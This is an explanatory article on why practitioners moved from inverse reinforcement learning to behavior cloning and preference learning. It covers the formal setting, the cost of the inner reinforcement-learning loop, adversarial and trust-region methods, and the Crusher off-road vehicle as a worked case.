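# Why practitioners moved from inverse reinforcement learning to direct imitation and preference learning

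## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what did it promise?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods that infer what an expert was trying to achieve from records of the expert's behavior. These methods produce a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions, whose total over time the expert seems to maximize. Engineers can then train a machine to maximize the same total. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function that somebody has written and searches for behavior that earns a high score.

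From 2000 onward, researchers proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way to teach robots and cars, and later as a way to give AI systems human values. Most developers now instead train a model to copy recorded actions, or ask people which of two behaviors is better and learn from the answers.

The appeal of IRL starts with the difficulty of writing reward functions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a highway driver weighs, including a safe following distance, the curb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Both could drive, but neither believed he could write down the weights. They add that the true reward might be "personal happiness", but an algorithm can't use that until someone expresses it as a function of the situations the car can be in. Engineers therefore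 adjusted rewards by hand until the behavior looked right, whereas we teach teenagers to drive by showing them how.

### The formal setting

Nearly all of this work describes the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the road segment a car is on. An *action* is a choice open to the agent, such as a left turn. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after an action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. If every action has only one possible result, the MDP is deterministic.

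The *horizon* is the number of steps before the task ends. It can be infinite, and then a discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards so that the total stays finite. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. With r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, the value of a policy is its expected total:

value = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

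An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure. In reinforcement learning, the whole MDP is given and the algorithm has to find a policy. In IRL, the reward is missing, and the algorithm has to infer it from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the states an expert met and the actions the expert took (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

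Behavior cloning uses the same recordings more directly, training a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It needs only these state-action pairs. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN, a 1988 driving system from Carnegie Mellon, among the method's first successes. ALVINN's network mapped a 30-by-32 image to driving actions through a single hidden layer of five units.

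Besides demonstrations, IRL needs a way to find out what a candidate policy would do, which can be a transition model, a simulator or the real environment. It needs this because the usual way to test a guess at the reward is to work out the behavior it implies.

Preference learning does not require anyone to perform the task. It learns a reward or a policy from judgments about which of two behaviors is better. Gleave and Toyer note that these comparisons can settle matters that demonstrations leave open, but require more mental work from the person making them.

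### From control theory to taxi drivers

The inverse question is older than machine learning. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, started from an optimal policy and looked for the criterion functions that lead to it, according to RAND's catalog summary. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, took a control law as given and sought every performance index, or measure of success, for which that law would be optimal. He solved the problem completely for a narrow case: a linear system with constant coefficients, measurable states, one control variable and a quadratic loss. In both versions, more than one function can fit the same policy, and this ambiguity has been a problem ever since.

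Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms that the later literature builds on. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) aimed to acquire skilled behavior from an expert and to discover what reward a natural system optimizes. They characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms. Two assume that the whole policy is known, while the third handles the realistic case, in which only a finite set of trajectories has been observed. They identified degeneracy as a key issue in all three, meaning that a large set of rewards fits the same behavior. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that picks the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This turns the search into a linear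 program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

Abbeel and Ng avoided the difficulty by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as "in the right lane" or "has just hit a car". The value of any policy is then the same weighted sum of its *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. This means the learner doesn't need to discover the true weights. If its feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is also within ε of the expert's, for any weights whose absolute values sum to no more than 1.

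Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from a random policy. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, solves the reinforcement learning problem for those weights, and adds the resulting policy to its collection. It repeats this until the margin falls below ε. The guarantee covers only behavior, and Abbeel and Ng say the procedure may never recover the expert's reward.

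Feature matching still leaves a choice, since many mixtures of policies can produce the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a principle from statistics: among all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature counts, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference the data do not require. In a deterministic setting that distribution has a simple form,

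P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

where R(path) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely. One extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The formula assigns probabilities to whole paths, whereas earlier probabilistic models assigned them to one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The earlier models would give the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third.

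For settings where the same action can lead to different states, Ziebart and colleagues could offer only an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has little effect on behavior. Gleave and Toyer explain that simply maximizing entropy over paths in such settings biases the model toward actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Ziebart's later version, maximum *causal* entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The two versions agree in deterministic settings.

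### A driver and a toll road

A small case shows the model at work. A driver commutes by one of two roads. The free road takes 25 minutes and the toll road takes 20. Over ten days the driver takes the free road eight times and the toll road twice. With only two paths, Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

P(free) / P(toll) = exp(R(free) − R(toll))

The observed ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the difference in reward is ln 4, about 1.39, in favor of the free road.

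With more roads there is no such shortcut, so the algorithm finds the answer by correcting its own predictions. In the two-road example, it starts with a difference of zero. The model predicts the free road on five days in ten, which is too few, so the difference has to rise. At 1.0 the prediction is 7.3 days, still too few. At 1.39 it is 8 days, and the corrections stop. Each correction requires working out the model's predictions again, which is trivial for two roads but takes a lot of computation for a robot.

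The two-road formula is the logit model of choice used in economics. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) formalizes the connection by showing that maximum-entropy IRL is a special case of a broader model of how drivers choose routes.

The 1.39 has no unit and no zero point. Adding 100 to the reward of both roads would not change any prediction. We also can't tell from the ten trips how much weight the driver gives to a minute and to the toll, because many pairs of weights give the same difference in reward.

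Ziebart and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to taxi routes. They collected GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and fitted road costs on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They then gave the model the start and end of each of 7,403 withheld trips and had it predict the route. Its predictions matched 78.8 percent of the distance driven, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that always chose the fastest route and 77.7 percent for the best rival IRL model. Most of the 6.4-point gain over the fastest-route model therefore came from learning drivers' preferences, and only about one point came from the maximum-entropy form. The comparison did not include behavior cloning.

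### What a learned reward was supposed to offer

Ng and Russell wrote that the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" is its reward function, not a policy for doing it, and they called this the presupposition on which all of reinforcement learning rests. The sentence is often quoted, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) still quoted it 23 years later. Ng and Russell were describing a premise of their field, and Abbeel and Ng took that premise as their reason to learn rewards. Together with what later authors added, it led to five promises: a reward is more compact than a policy, it transfers to new settings, it resists compounding error, it allows a machine to do better than its teacher, and people can inspect it.

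The cleanest early evidence that a compact reward helps comes from an experiment by Abbeel and Ng. They built a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided it into 64 regions, and placed rewards in a few of them. A policy has to specify a move for each of 16,384 cells, while the reward has only 64 weights, most of them zero. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. This fits their theory, in which the number of demonstrations that suffices depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. But the copying methods in this test were crude. One acted at random in any cell it had not seen the expert visit, and the others had to use a single rule for a whole region. The true reward was also built from exactly the features that the IRL algorithm received. The experiment therefore shows that a compact reward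 helps when one exists and the engineer already knows which features make it up.

A learned reward can apply in situations where a copied policy fails. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, imagine a robot that learns from example routes to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has no guidance for intersections the expert never visited. A reward that favors high speed limits and few stop signs applies there too. Following Russell, Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a little more noise in the outcomes of actions may spoil a copied policy while the reward stays valid. Osa and colleagues cite a four-legged robot that could plan across different terrain using a cost function for footsteps recovered from demonstrations. In the commuter example,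 if roadworks stretched the free road to 40 minutes, a policy that had only learned the old frequencies would still take it eight days in ten. A reward that weighs minutes against tolls could be used to choose again, provided the weights were right.

The standard complaint against cloning is compounding error, in which a small mistake takes the policy into a situation absent from its data, where it makes a larger one. Swamy and colleagues argue that IRL avoids this because the learner practices in the environment during training and so experiences the consequences of its mistakes before anyone relies on it. The argument seems sound to the extent that the practice environment resembles the real one. However, it is an argument for practice, and it involves a reward only because practice has to be scored.

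Abbeel and Ng promise performance "comparable to or better than" the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward. Only "comparable" is guaranteed, to within ε, because matching the expert's feature expectations earns only the same reward. Doing better requires optimizing the recovered reward and trusting it even where it favors different actions from the expert's. In the toll-road case, the best policy under the recovered reward takes the free road every day, and the model explains the two toll days as random errors. If the driver was late on those two mornings and paid to save five minutes, this policy discards the most sensible decisions in the data.

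The last promise was that people could inspect what had been learned. They can check a weighted list of features line by line, which is hard to do with a network that maps images to steering commands. Ziebart and colleagues could express their learned costs in seconds, so a driver could dispute the value given to each type of turn or to a mile of each type of road. Passing from one road segment to the next, for example, added 1.4 seconds. In Abbeel and Ng's experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. For the "nice" style, the algorithm returned a negative weight on collisions and its largest positive weight on the right lane, which the driver had preferred. For the "nasty" style, where the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was strongly positive. Abbeel and Ng remark that these weights generally make intuitive sense,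 though their theory guarantees nothing about them.

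## Why did inferring a reward take so much computation?

The algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and of Ziebart and colleagues guess a reward, solve for the behavior it implies, compare that behavior with the demonstrations, adjust the guess and repeat. The repeated adjustment is the *outer loop*. After each adjustment, the algorithm must solve a planning or reinforcement learning problem, called the *inner loop*, which takes nearly all the computation.

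The adjustment itself is simple. In maximum-entropy IRL, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out, the direction in which to move the reward weights is a subtraction:

change in weights ∝ expert's feature counts − feature counts expected under the current weights

If the recorded taxis cross one bridge per trip and the model's predicted trips cross two, the algorithm lowers the reward weight on bridges. It counts the crossings in the recordings only once, but after every adjustment it has to recompute the predicted crossings by averaging over all the paths a taxi could take.

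With a map, that average can take little computation. A driver who makes 20 moves through a street grid, each either north or east, has over a million possible paths, but they pass through only 231 crossings. A planner can work backward from the last crossings to the first without listing the paths. Road networks suit IRL for this reason, and Google Maps later relied on fast planners of this sort. A walking robot has no such map. Its joints can take any angle and its feet slip, so the learner has to discover by trial and error which movements score well, then do so again for the next guess at the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 overview, said many IRL algorithms were slow because of the reinforcement learning problem in their inner loop.

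### A game between a policy and a reward

Swamy and colleagues write the procedure as a game with two players. One chooses a policy π, and the other chooses a reward function f from a permitted set:

min over π, max over f, of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

Here π_E is the expert's policy, and J(π, f) is the value of the policy π when f supplies the rewards. The reward player picks the f that gives the expert the largest lead over the learner, and the policy player tries to shrink that lead. If the lead is zero for every permitted f, and the true reward is one of them, then the lead is also zero under the true reward. As in Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, this doesn't require identifying the true reward.

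The toll-road example shows why the game takes many rounds. The commuter, who is the expert, takes the free road on eight days in ten, and the learner starts by splitting its days evenly. A reward of +1 for the free road and −1 for the toll road gives the expert an average of 0.6 and the learner 0. The learner's best reply is to take the free road every day. The opposite reward then puts the expert ahead by 0.4, and the learner's best reply is to take the toll road every day. Left alone, the players would repeat this cycle forever.

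Algorithms reduce these swings by making one player respond to the whole history of the game. Maximum-entropy IRL changes the reward gradually and finds a new best policy after each change. Other versions pick the reward under which the current policy falls furthest short of the expert, then train the policy on the average of all the rewards so far. In their standard forms, both approaches require solving a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round.

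### The worst case

Swamy and colleagues use a tree to show how much computation a round can take. The learner starts at the root, chooses among |A| actions at each of T steps, and ends at one of |A|^T leaves. The expert always goes left. Each permitted reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a version with two actions, in which the guessed reward is also 1 at a spurious leaf elsewhere in the tree. Bad initialization alone could cause this. Nothing along the branches indicates where the rewards are, so the learner has to try leaf after leaf. Swamy and colleagues prove that in such a tree, standard IRL needs Ω(|A|^T) interactions with the environment, a number that grows at least in proportion to |A|^T, before it can return a policy whose shortfall from the expert is less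 than half of the best achievable value.

A task with 2 actions and 20 steps has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible paths. Trying each path once takes about 21 million moves, and adjusting the reward can then move the spurious leaf, so the search has to start again. A single demonstration of the same task contains 20 labeled decisions, all of them "left", and behavior cloning needs only those to reach the expert's leaf.

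This comparison is somewhat unfair to IRL. The tree is a worst case, whereas a robot learning to walk can score a little better for each step it takes before falling. A simulated move is also far easier to obtain than a human expert's decision. But the theorem shows that the difficulty comes from the search, so a better rule for adjusting the reward would not remove it. Swamy and colleagues call this approach counter-intuitive because it turns the relatively easy problem of imitation into a hard problem that the algorithm must solve repeatedly.

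### Doing less in each round

One way to reduce the computation is to solve the inner problem only partially. Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel published in 2016, uses this idea to estimate Z, the sum over all paths in the maximum-entropy formula. It samples paths from the policy and weights each one to correct for how often the policy produces it. After each change in the reward, the algorithm improves the policy a little, which shifts the sample toward the paths that contribute most to Z.

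This made it practical to learn a reward with a neural network on a robot. However, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the sample, and the sum omits any high-reward path that the policy never takes. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2021) also notes that early work relied on knowledge specific to robotics when it used deep learning to recover a cost and then applied optimal control.

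Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL, became the standard form of *adversarial imitation*, which trains a policy against a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's. First, the policy runs in a simulator. The classifier then trains on state-action pairs from both the policy and the expert, and for each pair it outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the expert. Next, a small reinforcement learning step updates the policy, with −ln(1 − D) as the reward. A pair with D = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.11, and a pair with D = 0.9 gets 2.30. These steps repeat until the classifier can do no better than output 0.5 for every pair, at which point the policy visits each state-action pair about as often as the expert does.

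Each round of GAIL costs a few gradient steps instead of a full solution. But the reward loses its meaning along the way. When training succeeds, every pair earns the same 0.69, and nobody can read from the classifier what the expert was after. (A 2018 variant called AIRL restructures the classifier to keep a reward that might transfer to new settings.)

Training can also become unstable before it gets that far. In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) trace this instability to the classifier comparing the expert only with the latest policy, which makes its reward a local correction that goes out of date as the policy changes. A classifier that is too accurate can also rate all of the learner's behavior near zero, giving the learner almost no indication of which changes would help. In their experiments with the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot,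 GAIL's scores fluctuated erratically during training and depended heavily on the number of classifier updates per policy update.

IQ-Learn, which Divyansh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the contest. It learns a single function, Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, with a bonus for randomness. With a manageable list of actions, the maximum-entropy policy follows from Q directly, because each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q). The reward follows too:

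r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state, which also comes from Q. The algorithm has one thing to learn, and there is no policy to re-solve after each change of reward.

The formula's drawback is that its last term subtracts the expected value of the next state, which requires knowing which states are likely to come next. Diwan and colleagues note that IQ-Learn therefore needs a model of the environment's dynamics to recover the reward. Swamy and colleagues object that such methods use samples to learn the dynamics into Q, only to filter them out again. Neither point matters much to someone who wants only the policy. The choice between IQ-Learn and behavior cloning then depends on performance alone, and IQ-Learn's results are mixed. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) gave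 each method a single expert trajectory on simulated locomotion tasks. IQ-Learn scored 3,425 on the one-legged Hopper, close to the expert's 3,633, but only 1,848 on the Humanoid, where the expert scored 5,501. Cloning scored 1,034 and 418.

### Starting from the expert's states

The demonstrations contain every state on the expert's path, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner's practice runs from those states. In the tree, a learner that starts one move from the end of the expert's path has two actions to try. When it then starts two moves from the end, it still has only two to try, because it has already learned the last move. Working back to the root this way takes 40 trials instead of a million. In general, the number of interactions per round grows polynomially with the number of steps, where before it could grow exponentially.

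The learner can also discover things by practicing that a clone can't. Swamy and colleagues imagine three rows, where only the bottom one is bad, and an expert who always walks along the middle. A clone copies the expert and goes straight. But a learner that tends to slip downward on its second step will find through practice that moving up first leaves room for the slip.

These resets loosen the guarantee. If the average training error is ε and the task has T steps, the shortfall from the expert can reach εT², so doubling the length of the task quadruples the possible loss. The classic bound for cloning grows the same way. For standard IRL, with error measured on runs from the normal starting point, the bound grows only in proportion to T. For example, a policy's only mistake might be to fall off a cliff at the first step. When practice runs start at random points along the expert's path,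 only one in T starts at the cliff, so the training error looks small even though every run starts there in use.

FILTER, the practical algorithm from Swamy and colleagues, starts each run from an expert state with probability α and from the usual starting point otherwise. Its bound is the smaller of the bounds for the two kinds of run. They tested it with 25 demonstrations per task on simulated walking robots and on mazes that an Ant had to cross. On the walking tasks, they had to make the simulator replace some of the learner's actions with random ones, because plain cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. FILTER beat both cloning and a strengthened version of GAIL in four of the five environments. Starting half the runs from expert states (α = 0.5) worked best for walking, while starting all of them there (α = 1) worked best for the mazes, where finding the way is the hard part.

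Chen and colleagues did not see these gains when they gave every method a single demonstration per task and the same training budget. FILTER scored below GAIL on all five walking tasks. On the Ant task, it scored −376, compared with 997 for GAIL and 5,926 for the expert. One trajectory gives a learner fewer and less varied places to start from, which may explain some of the difference.

A more basic obstacle is the need to put the learner into an arbitrary state, which most simulators allow but a laboratory doesn't. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to backflip, which nobody can place in midair halfway through the flip. They try two substitutes. The simpler one mixes the expert's recorded steps into the learner's training memory. On four walking tasks, this reached 90 percent of the expert's performance in 140 to 299 iterations of 5,000 steps each. The plain version took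 331 iterations on one task and had not reached that level on the other three when the runs ended. In the tree, though, a learner with this memory may still try every branch. The other substitute is pessimism, in which the algorithm assumes low value for any action missing from the data. In the tree, the data contain no moves to the right, so the learner doesn't explore there.

### Was adversarial imitation really unstable?

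New methods usually look good in the papers that introduce them, so comparisons by people who were not proposing a new algorithm deserve more weight. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank implemented several methods in one codebase, gave each the same tuning budget, and trained them on recordings from four simulated robots. The table shows average final scores over five runs.

| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
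|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Behavior cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| DRIL | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |

GMMIL and DRIL are not adversarial. GMMIL replaces GAIL's trained classifier with a fixed measure of similarity between the learner's behavior and the expert's. DRIL trains several clones and rewards the learner for staying where the clones agree. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank recommend trying non-adversarial methods first, and GAIL's results on Hopper and HalfCheetah support that advice.

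But the advice rests mainly on two methods, cloning and GMMIL. DRIL did worse than GAIL on two of the four robots, and GMMIL used more than 10 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as the others. The reinforcement learning algorithm used in these methods was also weak. On Walker2D, it scored only 536 when trained on the *true* reward, less than half the demonstrations' score.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) reports more favorable results. The team trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices. On the four easiest tasks, well-tuned adversarial imitation performed excellently, even without the restraints on the classifier that earlier work had considered necessary. They also found that the type of reinforcement learning algorithm used by Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank needed much more interaction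 with the environment than the alternatives, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

Getting these results still took careful tuning. Rescaling the inputs often mattered more than the choice of algorithm, and it could help greatly on one robot and hurt on another. Without explicit restraints, the classifier worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. The sign of the reward also mattered. GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is always positive, so on tasks that end when the robot falls over, a policy can collect reward just by staying upright. This reward did much better than its rivals on such tasks, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected for the bias, which showed that some of the apparent imitation had only been the robot staying upright.

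Most research used demonstrations from trained networks rather than people. Orsini and colleagues had human recordings for two tasks. On those tasks, a different reward formula worked best, the classifier needed stronger regularization, and giving it the expert's actions made results worse, though this had helped on most other tasks. They warn against generalizing from two tasks, but a team with human data still could not safely copy the published settings. It could not easily find its own either, because Orsini and colleagues chose theirs by checking scores on the true reward, and a team that had the true reward would not need IRL. Cloning also has settings to tune, but far fewer, and its training target stays fixed.

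### Trust regions

The newest methods aim for stability without returning to the full inner loop. They use a *trust region*, a technique from ordinary reinforcement learning that limits the size of each update.

Chen and colleagues put the limit on the reward, calculating how far it can move with a guarantee that the expert's recorded actions do not become less likely under the learned policy. The guarantee holds only if the algorithm finds the exact best policy after every move, which is the computation researchers had been trying to avoid. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, therefore runs only a few rounds of reinforcement learning and adjusts the limit as it goes. From one demonstration, it scored 5,967 on the Ant and 5,955 on the Humanoid, slightly above the expert on both. GAIL scored 997 and 508, and cloning scored 1,632 and 418.

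An earlier method, ML-IRL, had already achieved much of this improvement. It alternates one round of policy improvement with one small update to the reward, and it scored 5,383 and 5,573 in the same test. Both methods are slow. An iteration of PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL, although Chen and colleagues argue that steadier progress makes up for this. On harder tasks PIRO fell well short of the expert, scoring 9.4 against 26.9 in a medium-sized maze and 254 against 1,063 when learning from human recordings of a hand turning a pen.

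Diwan and colleagues limit the policy instead. Suppose their algorithm, TRIRL, is about to change the reward by a step of size ε. It updates the policy for the new reward but keeps it close to the previous policy, so the result is not the best policy for that reward. They prove that it *is* the best policy for a reward moved in the same direction by a smaller step, ε/(1 + η), where η measures how strongly the limit constrained the policy. TRIRL therefore keeps the policy and shortens the reward's step to match. If η is 3, the reward moves by a quarter of the intended step. Each round ends with a reward and the best policy for it, as in classic IRL, but requires only a local search.

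Across eight simulated tasks, including a walking and running humanoid robot, TRIRL's typical score was 0.79 and GAIL's was 0.33, where the expert scores 1. The 0.79 came from a version of TRIRL that departs slightly from the proof, and the version that follows it more closely scored 0.63. TRIRL also worked with near-perfect classifiers, which usually make GAIL fail. It needed about 82 seconds of computation per million steps on the Ant, compared with 51 for GAIL, and on average 7.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.1. Diwan and colleagues did not compare TRIRL with behavior cloning.

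Stable training therefore still takes more computation, but the trade-off is much milder than it was. Taking 1.6 times as long for training that works is a modest increase, and could be reasonable for someone with a good simulator and a spare graphics card. Researchers are still trying to reduce it, and in September 2026 *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* proposed removing the nested loop altogether.

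For anyone without a simulator, the amount of practice matters more than the computing time. The TRIRL runs on the Ant lasted about 30 million steps, which takes about 40 minutes on a graphics card. A physical robot making 50 moves a second would need a week, even if it never paused or broke. Behavior cloning doesn't need this practice because it trains only on the recordings.

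## What did engineers have to supply before inverse reinforcement learning could run?

Early IRL algorithms could only give weight to features that an engineer had already listed. Road maps already include many of these features, such as road type and speed limit, but most tasks don't come with such a list. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts 24 features in the reward that researchers recovered from an expert pilot's flying for a well-known series of helicopter maneuvers.

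If the list omits something the expert cares about, engineers can't tell from the output. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors correctly give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B to everyone else. But the dataset omits blood pressure, so patients with identical records receive different treatments, and standard IRL may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. In the maximum-entropy model from the toll-road example, B's reward would exceed A's by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. The best policy under that reward gives B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

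A related feature can make the error harder to spot. Suppose the dataset includes age, and low blood pressure is more common among older patients. IRL would then give A a higher reward for older patients. This would fit the records better but attribute the treatment choice to age instead of blood pressure, so an older patient with high blood pressure would become more likely to get the wrong treatment. More records of the same kind would not correct this.

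Benac and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctors' decisions look close to optimal. A large change suggests that a lot is missing from the records, though the method can't identify what. It also assumes that the doctors were right. Someone who trusts the records more than the doctors could read the same data as evidence that the doctors made mistakes.

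### A model, a good expert and a theory of mistakes

Classic IRL also needed a list of every possible state and action, and the probability of each transition between states. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) describes how researchers relaxed these requirements.

| Method | Form of the reward | Number of states | Transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
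| Maximum-entropy IRL (2008) | Weighted sum of features | Finite | Known |
| Relative-entropy IRL (2011) | Weighted sum of features | Can be infinite | Can be unknown |
| Deep maximum-entropy IRL (2015) | Neural network | Finite | Known |
| Guided cost learning (2016) | Neural network | Can be infinite | Can be unknown |

Even guided cost learning has to run its policy to collect sample paths, so engineers must supply either a simulator or a real machine on which failures are acceptable.

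The demonstrations had to be good as well. The earliest methods assumed that the expert acted optimally. Maximum-entropy IRL and Bayesian IRL, which computes how probable each candidate reward is instead of choosing one, made a weaker assumption. They allowed experts to make random mistakes, with each action's probability proportional to exp(Q), the rule that IQ-Learn also uses. Costly mistakes are therefore rarer than cheap ones: an action worth five units less than the best is under 1 percent as likely. In the blood-pressure example this assumption fails, because the supposed mistakes are not random: they all involve the same kind of patient. (Wrong models of human choice cause wider problems when the aim is to learn people's values.)

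### Crusher and the cost of rough ground

*Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes Crusher, an unmanned off-road vehicle whose task was to travel safely and as fast as possible between waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometers apart. Because Crusher could climb over boulders and push through dense vegetation, its planner needed a cost for each patch of ground, rather than just a map of passable and impassable areas. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and the planner searched for the route with the lowest total cost.

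Engineers first wrote the cost function by hand. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) found that the project's version-control logs recorded 145 changes to the structure of the cost function for the onboard sensors and more than 300 parameter changes. They considered copying the driver's actions instead, but objected that a copied policy only reacts to the current situation, while long routes through rough country require reasoning about consequences.

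They used maximum margin planning, which Nathan Ratliff and colleagues had published in 2006. It looks for costs that make the expert's route cheaper than every alternative, by a margin that grows with the difference between the two routes. Without the margin, the algorithm could set every cost to zero, and all routes would tie. There are far too many alternatives to check one by one, but the planner can find the route that comes closest to breaking the rule, and if that route passes, so do all the others. With w for the feature weights, the algorithm minimizes

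λ‖w‖² + cost(expert's route) − min over routes of [cost(route) − margin(route)]

The first term keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. The rest measures how far the expert's route falls short of beating other routes by the required margin. Training updates the weights by comparing feature counts, as in maximum-entropy IRL, so the penalty for crossing bushes falls if the expert's route crosses more of them than the planner's does. *Solving Real Problems on a Real System*, a research page about the method, describes "stealthy" demonstrations that taught a planner to prefer routes through heavy vegetation.

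An extension called LEARCH (for "learning to search") allows costs that are not weighted sums. In each round, it marks costs as too low for patches on the planner's route and too high for patches on the expert's route. It then trains a simple model to tell the two groups apart by their features, and uses that model to raise or lower costs across the whole map. Engineers still supplied the features, including the height of objects and the density of material at the level of the wheels and of the hull.

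For maps based on satellite images, an expert drew example routes on the image. This took 12 minutes for one 2-square-kilometer test site, while classifying the terrain and tuning the costs by hand took an hour. The learned map also reproduced withheld example routes better than the hand-tuned map, with an error of 0.43 against 0.56. Crusher drove more than 600 kilometers in sponsor-monitored tests with learned maps. For the onboard sensors, about 3 kilometers of demonstration driving were enough to match the hand-tuned function. In trials totaling more than 150 kilometers, the best learned version drove slightly faster, with no significant difference in safety stops.

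Engineers had to do a lot of work on the demonstrations before the algorithm could learn from them. Drivers often steered farther around obstacles than any cost function could justify. If a driver takes the long way across uniform grass, only a cost of zero makes that route optimal, so the algorithm keeps lowering the cost of grass. Silver and colleagues rebalanced the updates to prevent this. They also let the algorithm replace a driver's exact path with the lowest-cost one in a narrow corridor around it, and filtered out moments that contradicted the rest of a drive, such as the approach to a dead end that the driver had not yet seen.

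The costs also had to suit the planner. Crusher had a long-range planner and a short-range one that accounted for the vehicle's turning limits. When the team learned costs with the long-range planner alone and then drove with both, the rate of safety stops doubled.

Crusher is the clearest success of the three cases, and its conditions suited IRL unusually well. The team had a map, a fast planner, working features and skilled drivers. The team later extended the approach to driving styles in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012), where it again beat hand tuning and took less of the expert's time.

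### Letting a network find the features

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The algorithm still compares how often the expert visits each state with how often the current policy would, but it now uses backpropagation to update the network's weights based on the difference.

One of their tests used a grid of red and blue cells, in which each cell's reward depended on the block of nine cells around it. The reward was positive if exactly four were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colors can express this rule, because if a fourth blue cell raises the total on average, a fifth must raise it too. The network learned the rule with high accuracy, while the linear method failed. With convolutional layers, which combine information from neighboring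 cells, the network could also start from the raw map, so nobody had to compute the neighborhoods in advance.

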